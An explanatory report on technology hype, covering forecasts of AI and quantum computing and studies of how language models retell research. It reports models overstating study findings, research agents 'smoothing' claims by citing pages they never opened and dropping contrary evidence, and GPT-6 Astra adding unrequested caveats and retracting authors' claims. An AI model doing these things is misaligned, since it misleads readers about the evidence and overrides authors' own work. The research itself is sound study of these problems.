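Individual cases are easier to judge. In October 2019, Google announced that its quantum computer had taken 200 seconds to do a task that would take a supercomputer about 10,000 years. The Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf* warned that such a machine could crack the encryption of e-mail "in the blink of an eye". The underlying idea, which the physics-teaching paper puts in its harmless category, is sound. But the warning gave no realistic date and did not mention that organisations were already working on a defence. It exaggerated how soon the threat would arrive and how powerful the machine was. Another Dutch newspaper, *Het Parool*, covered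 the announcement cheerfully and suggested lightning-fast weather forecasts as a use, which one expert called "really far-fetched".

Fearful and enthusiastic coverage can rest on the same overestimate of a technology. A prediction that AI will soon replace radiologists is bad news for radiologists, but it also promotes AI by overstating what it can do. A sentiment score would count the prediction as negative coverage, which hides the overstatement.

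### How the predictions turned out

A forecast can be scored only if it has a date and a clear result, and most technology promises lack both. In Benjaminy and Bubela's sample, 87% of the articles gave no timeline for trials or treatment, even though many implied that help was close. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (2026) describes an advantage of being vague, which is that a broad description can interest a large audience, while a very specific use may exclude people.

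Benjaminy and Bubela list four predictions that did include dates. In 2001 a researcher hoped to begin human trials for one form of blindness within about two years, but they began in 2007. A 2008 article expected tests for another eye disease within five years, and they started in 2010. Another article that year suggested a treatment might be approved within two to three years, but in 2014 it was still in the last stage of trials. The fourth date had not yet arrived. These examples are illustrations, so they don't show how often such predictions were wrong. Benjaminy and Bubela also mention an earlier study of psychiatric genetics, which found that most timelines in the media were not met.

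AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent public predictions about AI. Five had come due by August 2026, and one was correct. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, as predicted. The other four were too optimistic about timing. They were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, outsmart any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in 2025.

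The one-out-of-five figure is less damning than it sounds because the site picks what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme. It also marks each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true three months late gets the same grade as one that never comes true.

### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters who answered more precise questions mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from AI experts, the general public, superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and Todd himself, who writes about AI.

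| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
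| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were more accurate than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. This fits the poor record on AI Forecast Ledger, where a delay of that size is enough for a forecast to count as a miss.

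The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median answer for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, was about 2054. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

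His scoring has limits. He had already argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. He also acknowledges that some of his early statements were too loose to grade strictly. The errors are not independent either. Progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters wrongly expected it to slow down again. That one assumption could have made dozens of forecasts too low. The results are therefore strong evidence that people underestimated AI in this period, but weak evidence that they always will.

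Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median guess of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now.

### Better models, flat profits

Business results look much less impressive than the test scores. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its work, and 44% said it was spreading AI across the whole organisation, up from 38% a year earlier. But only 37% credited AI with any improvement in operating profit, about the same as the year before. Around 6% called the effect significant and put it at 5% of profit or more.

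The same people were much more positive about their own work, with 80% saying AI had made them more productive. Both figures are self-reported, and few employees can tell how much of a company's profit is due to AI. The share could also stay flat while gains grew at the firms that already had some. Still, a flat share is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models quickly make most firms more profitable.

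It is easier to reconcile with the revenue in Todd's table. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes largely from their customers' spending, so it can double before those customers gain anything. About a fifth of the respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI.

To tell whether anyone exaggerated, the 37% has to be compared with a prediction. McKinsey's surveys include a prediction about jobs. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, 14% reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. The share expecting cuts in the next year has since risen to 39%. The two surveys may have reached different firms, but a gap this wide suggests that managers overestimated how fast AI would change their staffing, at a time when forecasters were underestimating how fast the models would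 improve.

A single article from early 2025 could easily have underestimated progress in mathematics and overestimated layoffs. If these errors were averaged into one hype score, they might cancel out and make the article look accurate. The same applies to a model trained on the article, so tests for inherited hype need to score claims about capability, timing and business effects separately.

The two standards also give different results here. In early 2025, nobody could know whether the faster pace of progress would last, so a writer who declared it certain would have failed the evidence standard but turned out to be right. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted AI's breakthrough in mathematics, in July 2025, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success shows that Marcus was too sure of the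 opposite, though not how good Schmidt's evidence was. A model that had learned to dismiss every bold claim about AI would have made the same mistake as Marcus.

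## Do models exaggerate research findings when they retell them?

People increasingly ask a chatbot what a study found instead of reading the study or a news story about it. Researchers can check the chatbot's summary as they would a press release or news story, by comparing it with the original study. Most of this research uses studies from medicine and psychology, where papers are plentiful and a misleading summary of a treatment could harm patients.

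A model can exaggerate a finding by applying it to people or conditions the study did not cover (overgeneralization) or by stating it with more confidence than the source did (certainty inflation). It can also repeat spin that was already in the source.

### Summaries that widen a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals. Human coders then looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

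- a "generic", which is a claim about a whole category with no "some", "many" or percentage, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, so that a treatment "is" effective and not just "was" effective in one trial
- a recommendation about what to do

Only 20% of the 100 medical abstracts contained a conclusion of this sort. The models' summaries of those abstracts contained them more often:

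| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |

Subtracting the abstracts' own 20% gives the amount each model added. For the three worst models (ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek), this ranged from 26% to 73%, depending on the model and the prompt. These models hardly ever made the opposite change, from a broad conclusion to a narrow one. The Claude models stayed closest to the originals, and chance could explain their remaining differences.

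Some of the changes were serious. LLaMA 3.3 called the diabetes drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract reported only that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, and that the drug did not affect body mass index.

Many other changes were slight. For the four older models, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that changed the past tense to the present, with every prompt Peters and Chin-Yee used. Writing that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with less cancer, for example, counts as overgeneralizing if the study found that it "was associated" with less cancer. New recommendations, which are more likely to change what a doctor does, appeared in at most 10 of 200 summaries by any of these models.

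In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) later tested how much such wording matters. They showed research conclusions to 432 people, and to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 chats each. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". On a five-point scale of how widely the finding applied, the past tense lowered ratings by 0.36 points and hedges by 0.30. The wording therefore has a modest effect on how people understand a finding.

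The two models rated generic claims as more widely applicable than people did. Compared with laypeople's ratings, ChatGPT-5's were 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek's 0.53 points higher, while psychologists' were about 0.3 points lower and biomedical researchers' about 0.5 points lower. Both models also rated the claims as much more credible, by 1.05 and 0.69 points.

Peters and colleagues then asked models and people how best to report a statistically significant treatment effect of medium size. ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged "is an effective treatment" in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% for people, and often explained that confident wording is easier for non-experts to use. DeepSeek usually preferred "this study suggests", as most people did. Rating a sentence differs from writing a summary, so these results do not prove that a preference for confident wording causes overgeneralization,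 but the two are consistent, at least for ChatGPT-5.

### Asking for accuracy

Most models did worse when given the accuracy request in the table, which told them not to introduce any inaccuracies. Across all models, the request roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.1 to 3.3 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, became more careful. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the overall effect to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation.

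Lowering the temperature worked better. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. Summaries written at zero had 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion than those written at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. That would lower the score almost by definition, since the score depends heavily on tense, but it would not restore a dose or time limit that the summary left out.

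Several of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which were about as restrained as the articles themselves. This is a demanding comparison, because the experts were specialists writing for other specialists and the models had not been told to write for that audience. University press offices might exaggerate much more than these experts did.

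Newer models overgeneralized more than older ones in this study, but Peters and Chin-Yee tested even the newest models in March 2025, and developers have since replaced all of them. The study is good evidence that widely used assistants had this problem, but it doesn't show how today's models behave.

### Models that read spun abstracts

Like the studies of press releases, these comparisons miss any exaggeration in the source itself. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that exaggeration affects models. It used 30 pairs of cancer abstracts from the trial in which Boutron and colleagues found that spin raised clinicians' ratings of a treatment by 0.7 points out of 10. None of the treatments described in the abstracts had shown a significant benefit on its own trial's main outcome. In each pair, one abstract has spin and the other reports the same trial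 neutrally. For example, one spun abstract concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the alternative, while the neutral version says that it was not more effective.

The 22 models tested are also old now. They include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama. When Yun and colleagues asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%, while a few models gave the same answer for every abstract.

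Spin still raised the models' ratings of the treatment by 3.4 points on average, nearly five times the effect on clinicians. All 22 models reacted more strongly than the clinicians had, including those that were good at detecting spin.

The models may have overrated the spun trials, but they may also have taken the neutral conclusion, "not more effective", more literally than a clinician would. Some spun abstracts also leave out facts that a reader would need. One reports that adding a procedure to a standard examination for precancerous cells raised detection from 11.4% to 14.4% in women with mildly abnormal test results. The neutral version gives the figures for all the women, 19.9% and 21.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit 7 from the spun version, which omitted the overall result, and 3 from the neutral one. But the clinicians faced the same omissions,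 so the comparison does show that the models relied more than the clinicians did on how the abstract presented the trial.

Yun and colleagues tried several remedies in the prompt. Telling the model whether the abstract contained spin cut the average gap from 3.4 points to 1.9. Giving it its own earlier verdict cut the gap only to 2.6. The gap fell most, to 1.1, when they asked the model in a single prompt first whether the abstract had spin and then how beneficial the treatment was. GPT-4o Mini's ratings for the detection example became 4 and 2.

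The researchers repeated the experiment on 150 abstracts about orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity, using GPT-4o to write the neutral versions. The gap was smaller, at 2.0 points. Correct labels again roughly halved the gap, but the models' own labels made no difference. Nobody supplies correct labels in practice, so the two-step prompt that succeeded earlier is more useful, although it also worked less well on the new abstracts.

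The models also passed on spin through their summaries. All 22 wrote plain-language summaries of the cancer abstracts, and three of the models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. They rated treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, depending on the rater, when the summaries came from spun abstracts rather than neutral ones. The abstracts themselves had a similar effect, so there is no clear sign that the models amplified the spin. The difference might be smaller for human readers, because the three raters were unusually sensitive to spin.

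### From "may" to "is"

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty inflation in newer models. They compare how confident a text sounds before and after a model rewrites it. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, then for each rewrite:

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain. The main measure is the share of rewrites in which certainty changed at all:

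certainty distortion = number of rewrites with δ ≠ 0 ÷ number of rewrites

How confident a sentence sounds can't be measured directly, so Belem and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5.4 mini, which of two texts sounded more confident, without telling it which was the original. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and they counted contradictory answers as no change. They also asked 129 people to judge a sample of 240 pairs. The people agreed only weakly with one another, but the model matched their average judgment better than a typical person did.

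Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers, either as a plain paraphrase or as a sentence for *The New York Times*. Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the sentences, depending on the model, and rewriting them as news changed 44% to 75%. The rates were lower for 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, at 24% to 38% for paraphrases and 13% to 27% for simplified versions meant for patients.

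The certainty distortion rate includes both increases and decreases in certainty, so a rate of 75% does not mean that a model exaggerated three-quarters of the findings. On the scientific sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 raised certainty between 1.5 and 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often. On the X-ray reports, Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

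Most of these are small, cheap models, so Belem and colleagues also tested larger versions of three of them. The results for news rewriting show how differently the families behave (the last column is the first minus the second):

| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
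| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Larger Claude models inflated findings less often than smaller ones, but still more often than they deflated them. The larger Gemini model inflated findings as often as the smaller one. The full GPT-5.4 distorted 46% of the findings, but it lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it.

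News articles written by people about the same findings changed certainty in only 24% of cases. Belem and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison with the models, so it does not establish that models exaggerate two or three times as much as journalists. The journalists had more context than a single sentence and had their own editorial aims. The sample also includes only findings whose news version closely matched the original in content, which may have removed some of the worst human exaggeration. The 24%, like the models' rates, counts decreases in certainty as well as increases.

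### Longer texts and repeated rewriting

A finding is often rewritten several times, for example from abstract to press release to news story to social media post. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times. With scientific sentences, nearly all the distortion came in the first paraphrase. With X-ray reports, it kept growing, always towards more certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. X-ray reports contain about three times as many words of doubt per hundred words as the scientific sentences, so the models may have had more of them left to drop in each new paraphrase, though the experiment does not establish this.

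The imbalance was also stronger in longer texts. When the models paraphrased or summarised 500 whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of only 15% to 25% of the claims, but increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Even GPT-5.4 nano, which was balanced on single sentences, raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it. These figures are less reliable because the judging model first had to match each claim in the original with its counterpart in the rewrite, and nobody has properly checked that matching against human judgement.

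An explicit instruction to preserve the original's degree of certainty partly helped. Combined with instructions to keep the meaning and not to invent anything, it lowered distortion from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news, and removed most of the tilt towards overstating certainty. The other two instructions alone had not changed that tilt. With the full prompt, overstatements and understatements mostly cancel out across many summaries, but a reader of one summary still has about a 40% chance of getting the wrong degree of confidence.

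Setting the temperature to zero increased distortion in every model, mostly by adding inflation, which is the opposite of what Peters and Chin-Yee found. As with lists of the best fields to study, a model that always chooses the most likely answer could exaggerate every time instead of often, but that would not explain the earlier result. The two studies used different models, tasks and definitions of exaggeration. Until someone tests both measures on the same summaries, a low temperature is not a reliable way to reduce exaggeration.

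### Models that take claims back

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how researchers use chatbots to revise their papers, provides the most direct counter-evidence. The study gave twelve models 77 paragraphs from computer-science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. It counted qualifications in the revisions that had no basis in the original paragraph, such as a remark that the results "do not by themselves establish" some conclusion.

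The original authors wrote almost none of these. GPT-4o and the next few versions added hardly any, but the number rose clearly from GPT-5.5 on. GPT-6 Astra added about 1.3 per hundred words when it revised discussions and analyses of results. It also weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims, compared with 8% to 17% for the Claude, DeepSeek and Grok models. It retracted 8% of the claims outright, and no other model retracted more than 1%.

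The request mattered as much as the model. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model, including GPT-6 Astra, added unsupported qualifications. When they asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph without mentioning reviewers, GPT-6 Astra retracted as many claims as before and added about 80% as many qualifications. A request for accuracy had led most of the older models to make broader claims, so similar instructions can evidently have opposite effects on different models and tasks.

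A request to address a reviewer's likely concerns was the strongest trigger for backing down. Two PhD students read the full papers to judge whether GPT-6 Astra had been right to do so. They examined 58 claims, most of which an automatic coder had marked as retracted. Both students considered 28 of the model's changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. Of the 18 changes that both called retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary. In one warranted case, the authors had attributed a result to input length without separating length from other features of the data.

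The added qualifications were less useful. The two students checked 60 of them, from GPT-6 Astra and two other models, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. These are small numbers from a single field, but they show a weakness in treating the source as the standard. The measure of certainty distortion would have counted all 16 warranted qualifications as errors, although each corrected an overstatement in the source.

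In another test, each model reviewed a paragraph and then revised it in response. After one round, three recent GPT versions had retracted between 11% and 25% of the original claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. In one case, the authors had said that their network was more stable, and the revision stated that they did not claim this.

Liao and colleagues recommend that authors check each new qualification against their own evidence. In their study, four PhD students found GPT-6 Astra's defensive versions harder to read than its polished ones, and thought the authors sounded less certain in the defensive ones.

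### Why models might change the certainty

Belem and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between whether a model supported or opposed a scientific claim when asked and whether it strengthened or weakened the claim when rewriting it. The correlation was about −0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

Another explanation the researchers offer is that models learn the writing habits of each kind of text, though their experiments do not identify the cause. Science journalism favours confident language and often drops hedges, as the studies of press releases and news found, while radiologists have firm conventions for expressing doubt. A model that picked up these habits in pretraining might apply them whatever the original said. This would be inheritance, and it fits two results. All five models distorted certainty more when writing news than when paraphrasing, and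 all five distorted scientific findings more than X-ray reports.

Imitating journalists doesn't explain everything, because models also changed the certainty of many findings when they only had to paraphrase them. Another possible explanation for the difference between science and X-rays is that a model's training text may include hundreds of similar statements about a general finding but nothing about a particular patient's lungs. If models do distort findings more than human journalists, they are not simply copying the average news story, so something must be amplifying the habit.

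The rival hypothesis is that post-training rewards confidence. People who compare two answers may prefer the one that sounds fluent and decisive, and a model trained on their choices would learn to drop hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this as a reason newer models overgeneralized more. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which a preference for confident wording appeared only after training on human preferences, but that work concerned answering questions, not rewriting text.

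Recent GPT versions behave in ways that a simple form of either hypothesis can't easily explain. GPT-6 Astra leaves a claim alone when polishing a paragraph but retracts the same claim when revising the paragraph for reviewers, which it would not do if training had given it one fixed slant. Differences in register can explain this, since replies to reviewers are full of concessions. Post-training can also push towards caution, depending on who gives the rewards. Liao and colleagues had two AI models score the revised paragraphs, and when they removed only the unsupported qualifications, the overall scores fell by 0.8 points out of 10. A developer who trained on such scores would be rewarding caveats, most of which the human checkers had called redundant. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anything like this happened, and none of these experiments compares a base model with the assistant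 made from it.

### Reports built from many sources

Research agents are programs that search the web, collect documents and write long reports with citations. Unlike a summary of one paper, these reports can exaggerate by leaving out conflicting sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. A smoothed claim has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than the documents as a whole justify.

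To measure smoothing, they extract a report's main conclusions and run two further agents over everything the report cites. One looks for evidence that supports each conclusion, and the other for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judging model sorts the findings by topic and scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading.

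Many of the examples concern AI research, so this work is more relevant to technology hype than the medical studies are. One report stated that a method for training models across institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of data differing between institutions. According to the cited papers, the method reduces the problem, but performance still gets worse as the differences grow. Another report described three ways to run a model with fewer resources, each supported by some evidence, and claimed that together they would keep enormous models fast, though none of its sources had tested the combination.

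Singha Roy and colleagues ran seven systems on four collections of research questions. Two versions of GPT-5.6 smoothed the least, scoring 3 or more on 23% to 32% of their claims. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored that high on 45% to 60% of theirs, two open research agents on 55% to 73%, and Gemini Deep Research on 85% to 93%. Claude had been the most faithful model family in the 2025 study of summaries, so doing well on one kind of retelling does not guarantee doing well on another.

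The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. In a human check, a person gave a score of 3 or higher to only 62% of the claims that the judging model had scored that high, and two people disagreed with each other fairly often. The method looks for overstated claims but not understated ones, so it cannot show whether an agent is overconfident on balance. There were also no human-written reports for comparison, and human reviewers leave out inconvenient studies too.

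Part of the problem is that the agents rarely open the pages they cite. On one collection, the smaller GPT-5.6 model, Luna, opened 19% of its cited pages, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on short search-engine extracts, which seldom include a paper's limitations.

Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full text of the documents and instructions to match each claim to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The documents alone reduced the shares only to 23% and 51%, and the instructions alone to 26% and 44%. The reports kept most of their main conclusions but stated the conditions under which they held.

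Smoothing was also more pronounced when users asked which of two approaches looked more promising and why, because that wording pushes an agent to pick one and then leave out the evidence for the other.

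## Do models rate AI more highly than comparable alternatives?

A request for advice, unlike a request to summarise a paper, comes with no source to check the answer against, so the answer depends largely on what the model learned in training. Trabelsi and colleagues have run the most thorough tests of whether that learning leads models to favour AI. The first version of their study, from January 2026, covered 17 models. The revised version covers 11, most of them newer: GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 and seven open models.

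### Recommendation lists

The hundred advice questions cover investment, study, careers and start-ups, with five questions in each area and five wordings of each question. An instruction told the models to list exactly five items, strongest first, with no explanations or caveats. How often AI appeared depended heavily on the area:

| Area | Lists that include AI | Average position when included |
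|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 99% | 1.02 |
| Study | 99% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.74 |
| Investment | 41% | 1.32 |
| All | 75% | 1.23 |

Some of this spread comes from the questions. Ten of the 25 investment questions ask about asset classes or portfolio strategies, where AI is an unlikely answer. If the models never named it there, it must have appeared in about 69% of the other investment lists. The start-up questions favor AI, because most of them ask for software or product ideas and the scoring rule counts any item with "AI" in its name. For example, "AI-powered bookkeeping" would count as a recommendation of AI, though it is at least as much a recommendation of bookkeeping software.

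These figures measure how prominent AI is in the models' recommendations, but they can't show bias because there is no correct list to compare them with. Trabelsi and colleagues cite concurrent work that found that words like "best" and "right now" make models recommend AI more often, so a plain "What should I study?" might produce a figure lower than 75%.

### Salaries for matched jobs

Models' salary estimates can be checked against recorded salaries. Trabelsi and colleagues took these from H-1B visa applications, which American employers file to hire foreign specialists, for the fiscal years 2023 to 2025. They matched 1,002 jobs with an AI title to 1,002 without one by year, state, industry, detailed occupation and wage level, which is a government grade for the experience and responsibility a job requires. One of the eleven models, Qwen3.6-27B, had sorted the titles into AI and non-AI.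 A human expert checked 200 of them and agreed with 190, and leaving Qwen3.6-27B out of the salary test hardly changed the result.

The models saw the job title, occupation, city, industry and number of positions, and had to estimate the salary as a single number. On average they overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the matched salaries by 3.5%. The difference between these signed errors, 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 8.8), is the pro-AI bias, which every model showed.

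The benchmark is weaker than that narrow interval suggests. The "salary" in this test is the prevailing wage on the application, roughly the going rate for the occupation in that area. The employer must pay at least that much and may well pay more. Employers usually take the figure from government tables organized by occupation, area and wage level, not job title. Trabelsi and colleagues matched jobs on nearly the same details, so two matched jobs would have similar prevailing wages even if the AI job paid much better.

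If AI jobs pay about 7% more than matched jobs, relative to their prevailing wages, then the models have no pro-AI bias about actual pay. The applications also list the pay each employer offered, so repeating the comparison with those figures would largely settle whether the models are biased in this way.

### Changing only the job title

Matched jobs can still differ in ways that affect the estimate, such as the city. In a follow-up, Trabelsi and colleagues changed nothing but the title. They took 495 pairs, each with one AI job and one other job, and asked about both jobs under both titles. They then averaged the differences between the estimates on a logarithmic scale and converted the result to a percentage:

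title effect = exp(average of [ln(estimate with AI title) − ln(estimate with other title)]) − 1

The AI title raised the wage estimate by 10.2%, but in the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only about 2.7% more than the jobs they were paired with.

If a job pays $150,000 under an ordinary title, the matching AI job would pay about $154,000, based on the recorded premium. A model that estimated the ordinary job's salary exactly right would typically estimate about $165,300 for the AI job, which is about $11,300, or 7.3%, too high.

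The other details stayed fixed, so the title must have caused the higher estimates, but the experiment does not show which part of the title did. Trabelsi and colleagues swapped whole titles because too few real titles differed only by an AI label. "Machine learning scientist" may suggest a doctorate as well as a field, and a model might be raising its estimate because of the doctorate.

The follow-up is strong evidence that models attach a pay premium to AI job titles, but only moderate evidence that the premium is too large. The 2.7% figure comes from prevailing wages, so it may understate how much more AI jobs really pay.

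### Degrees and certificates in AI

The last experiment uses counts of degrees and certificates instead of wages. American colleges report how many of these each programme awards every year. Trabelsi and colleagues selected 304 yearly totals from 2022 to 2024 for AI programmes and 304 for neighbouring subjects such as computer science, information technology and cybersecurity. They matched the totals by year, level of award, kind of college and number of awards the year before. The models received a description of the programme and the college, along with the previous year's total, and estimated the total for the selected year.

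A percentage error is undefined when the true number is zero, so the researchers added one to both numbers:

error = ln[(1 + estimated awards) ÷ (1 + actual awards)]

Adjusted for the previous year's awards, the ratio inside the brackets was 28% higher for AI programmes (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). For example, a model that correctly estimated 19 awards for a computing programme would typically estimate about 25 for an AI programme that also made 19.

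Real growth in AI education can't explain this gap, because the actual totals already include it. A bigger concern is that more than a third of the totals (209 of 608) were zero, and a small error on a zero total can produce a large ratio. An estimate of 5 for a programme that made no awards gives a ratio of 6, the same as an estimate of 119 for a programme that made 19.

New programmes often have no graduates yet, and AI programmes tend to be newer. Of the eligible AI totals, 27% had no record from the previous year, compared with 7% in the other subjects. The matching accounts for this, but when Trabelsi and colleagues dropped every programme without an earlier record, the gap halved to 15% and the confidence interval barely excluded zero.

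The results also varied from 18% in 2022 to 8% in 2023 and 54% in 2024, and only the 2024 result was statistically significant. A comparison within the same colleges gave 33%, but it used only 116 totals. The models probably overestimate the number of AI graduates, but by how much is very uncertain.

### How consistent is the preference?

| Model | Lists that include AI | Salary bias (percentage points) | Relative overestimate for AI programmes |
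|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 8.0 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71% | 18.9 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 4.6 | 13% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 5.8 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85% | 7.4 | 12% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 57% | 5.0 | 23% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65% | 8.1 | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 4.6 | 55% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 73% | 8.8 | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81% | 5.9 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81% | 5.6 | 7% |

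Both measures of bias are positive for all eleven models, although five of the programme results, each considered alone, could be due to chance. This agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent results would be, because the models learned from overlapping text and answered the same questions.

Which models favour AI most depends largely on which of the three columns is used. DeepSeek has by far the largest salary bias but names AI less often than average. Llama has one of the smallest salary biases but one of the largest programme errors. Across the eleven models, the correlation between any two columns is roughly between −0.1 and 0.1. Eleven models is a small sample and the programme figures are imprecise, but if each model had one general tendency to favour AI, the columns should correlate more strongly. The tests may be measuring separate tendencies.

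Trabelsi and colleagues ran the models with little or no reasoning, and the salary and programme questions allowed little more than a number as an answer. An assistant asked about salaries today may reason at length or search the web before answering, and either might shrink the bias. The researchers did not test this. They also did not put the questions to people, so we can't compare the models' errors with those of a careers adviser.

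In the January version, closed models had an average salary bias of 10.3 points, compared with 4.2 for open models. Closed models did not show a larger effect in the revised version's title experiment, where the AI title raised estimates by 9.5% in closed models and 10.5% in open ones. The revision used mostly newer models and, unlike the January version, matched jobs by wage level. Either change could explain the different result.

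The January version also contained an experiment on the models' internal representations, which the revision omits. A language model converts each phrase into a long list of numbers, and phrases it treats as related tend to get similar lists. In 12 open models, "artificial intelligence" was on average closer than any of 13 other fields to phrases such as "the leading academic discipline". But it was also the closest to neutral phrases and to negative ones such as "the most disappointing academic discipline".

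AI was therefore central in these models but not especially linked to praise. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that this centrality could help explain why AI comes up so readily in lists. That is plausible, but in spaces with this many dimensions, some points lie close to many others for purely geometric reasons.

### AI, or anything fashionable?

No published study appears to have run the salary or programme tests with another technology, so we don't know whether the bias is specific to AI. A model that overestimates the salary of a machine learning engineer might do the same for a blockchain developer or a quantum engineer. The title experiment would be easy to adapt, because the visa records include many kinds of technical jobs.

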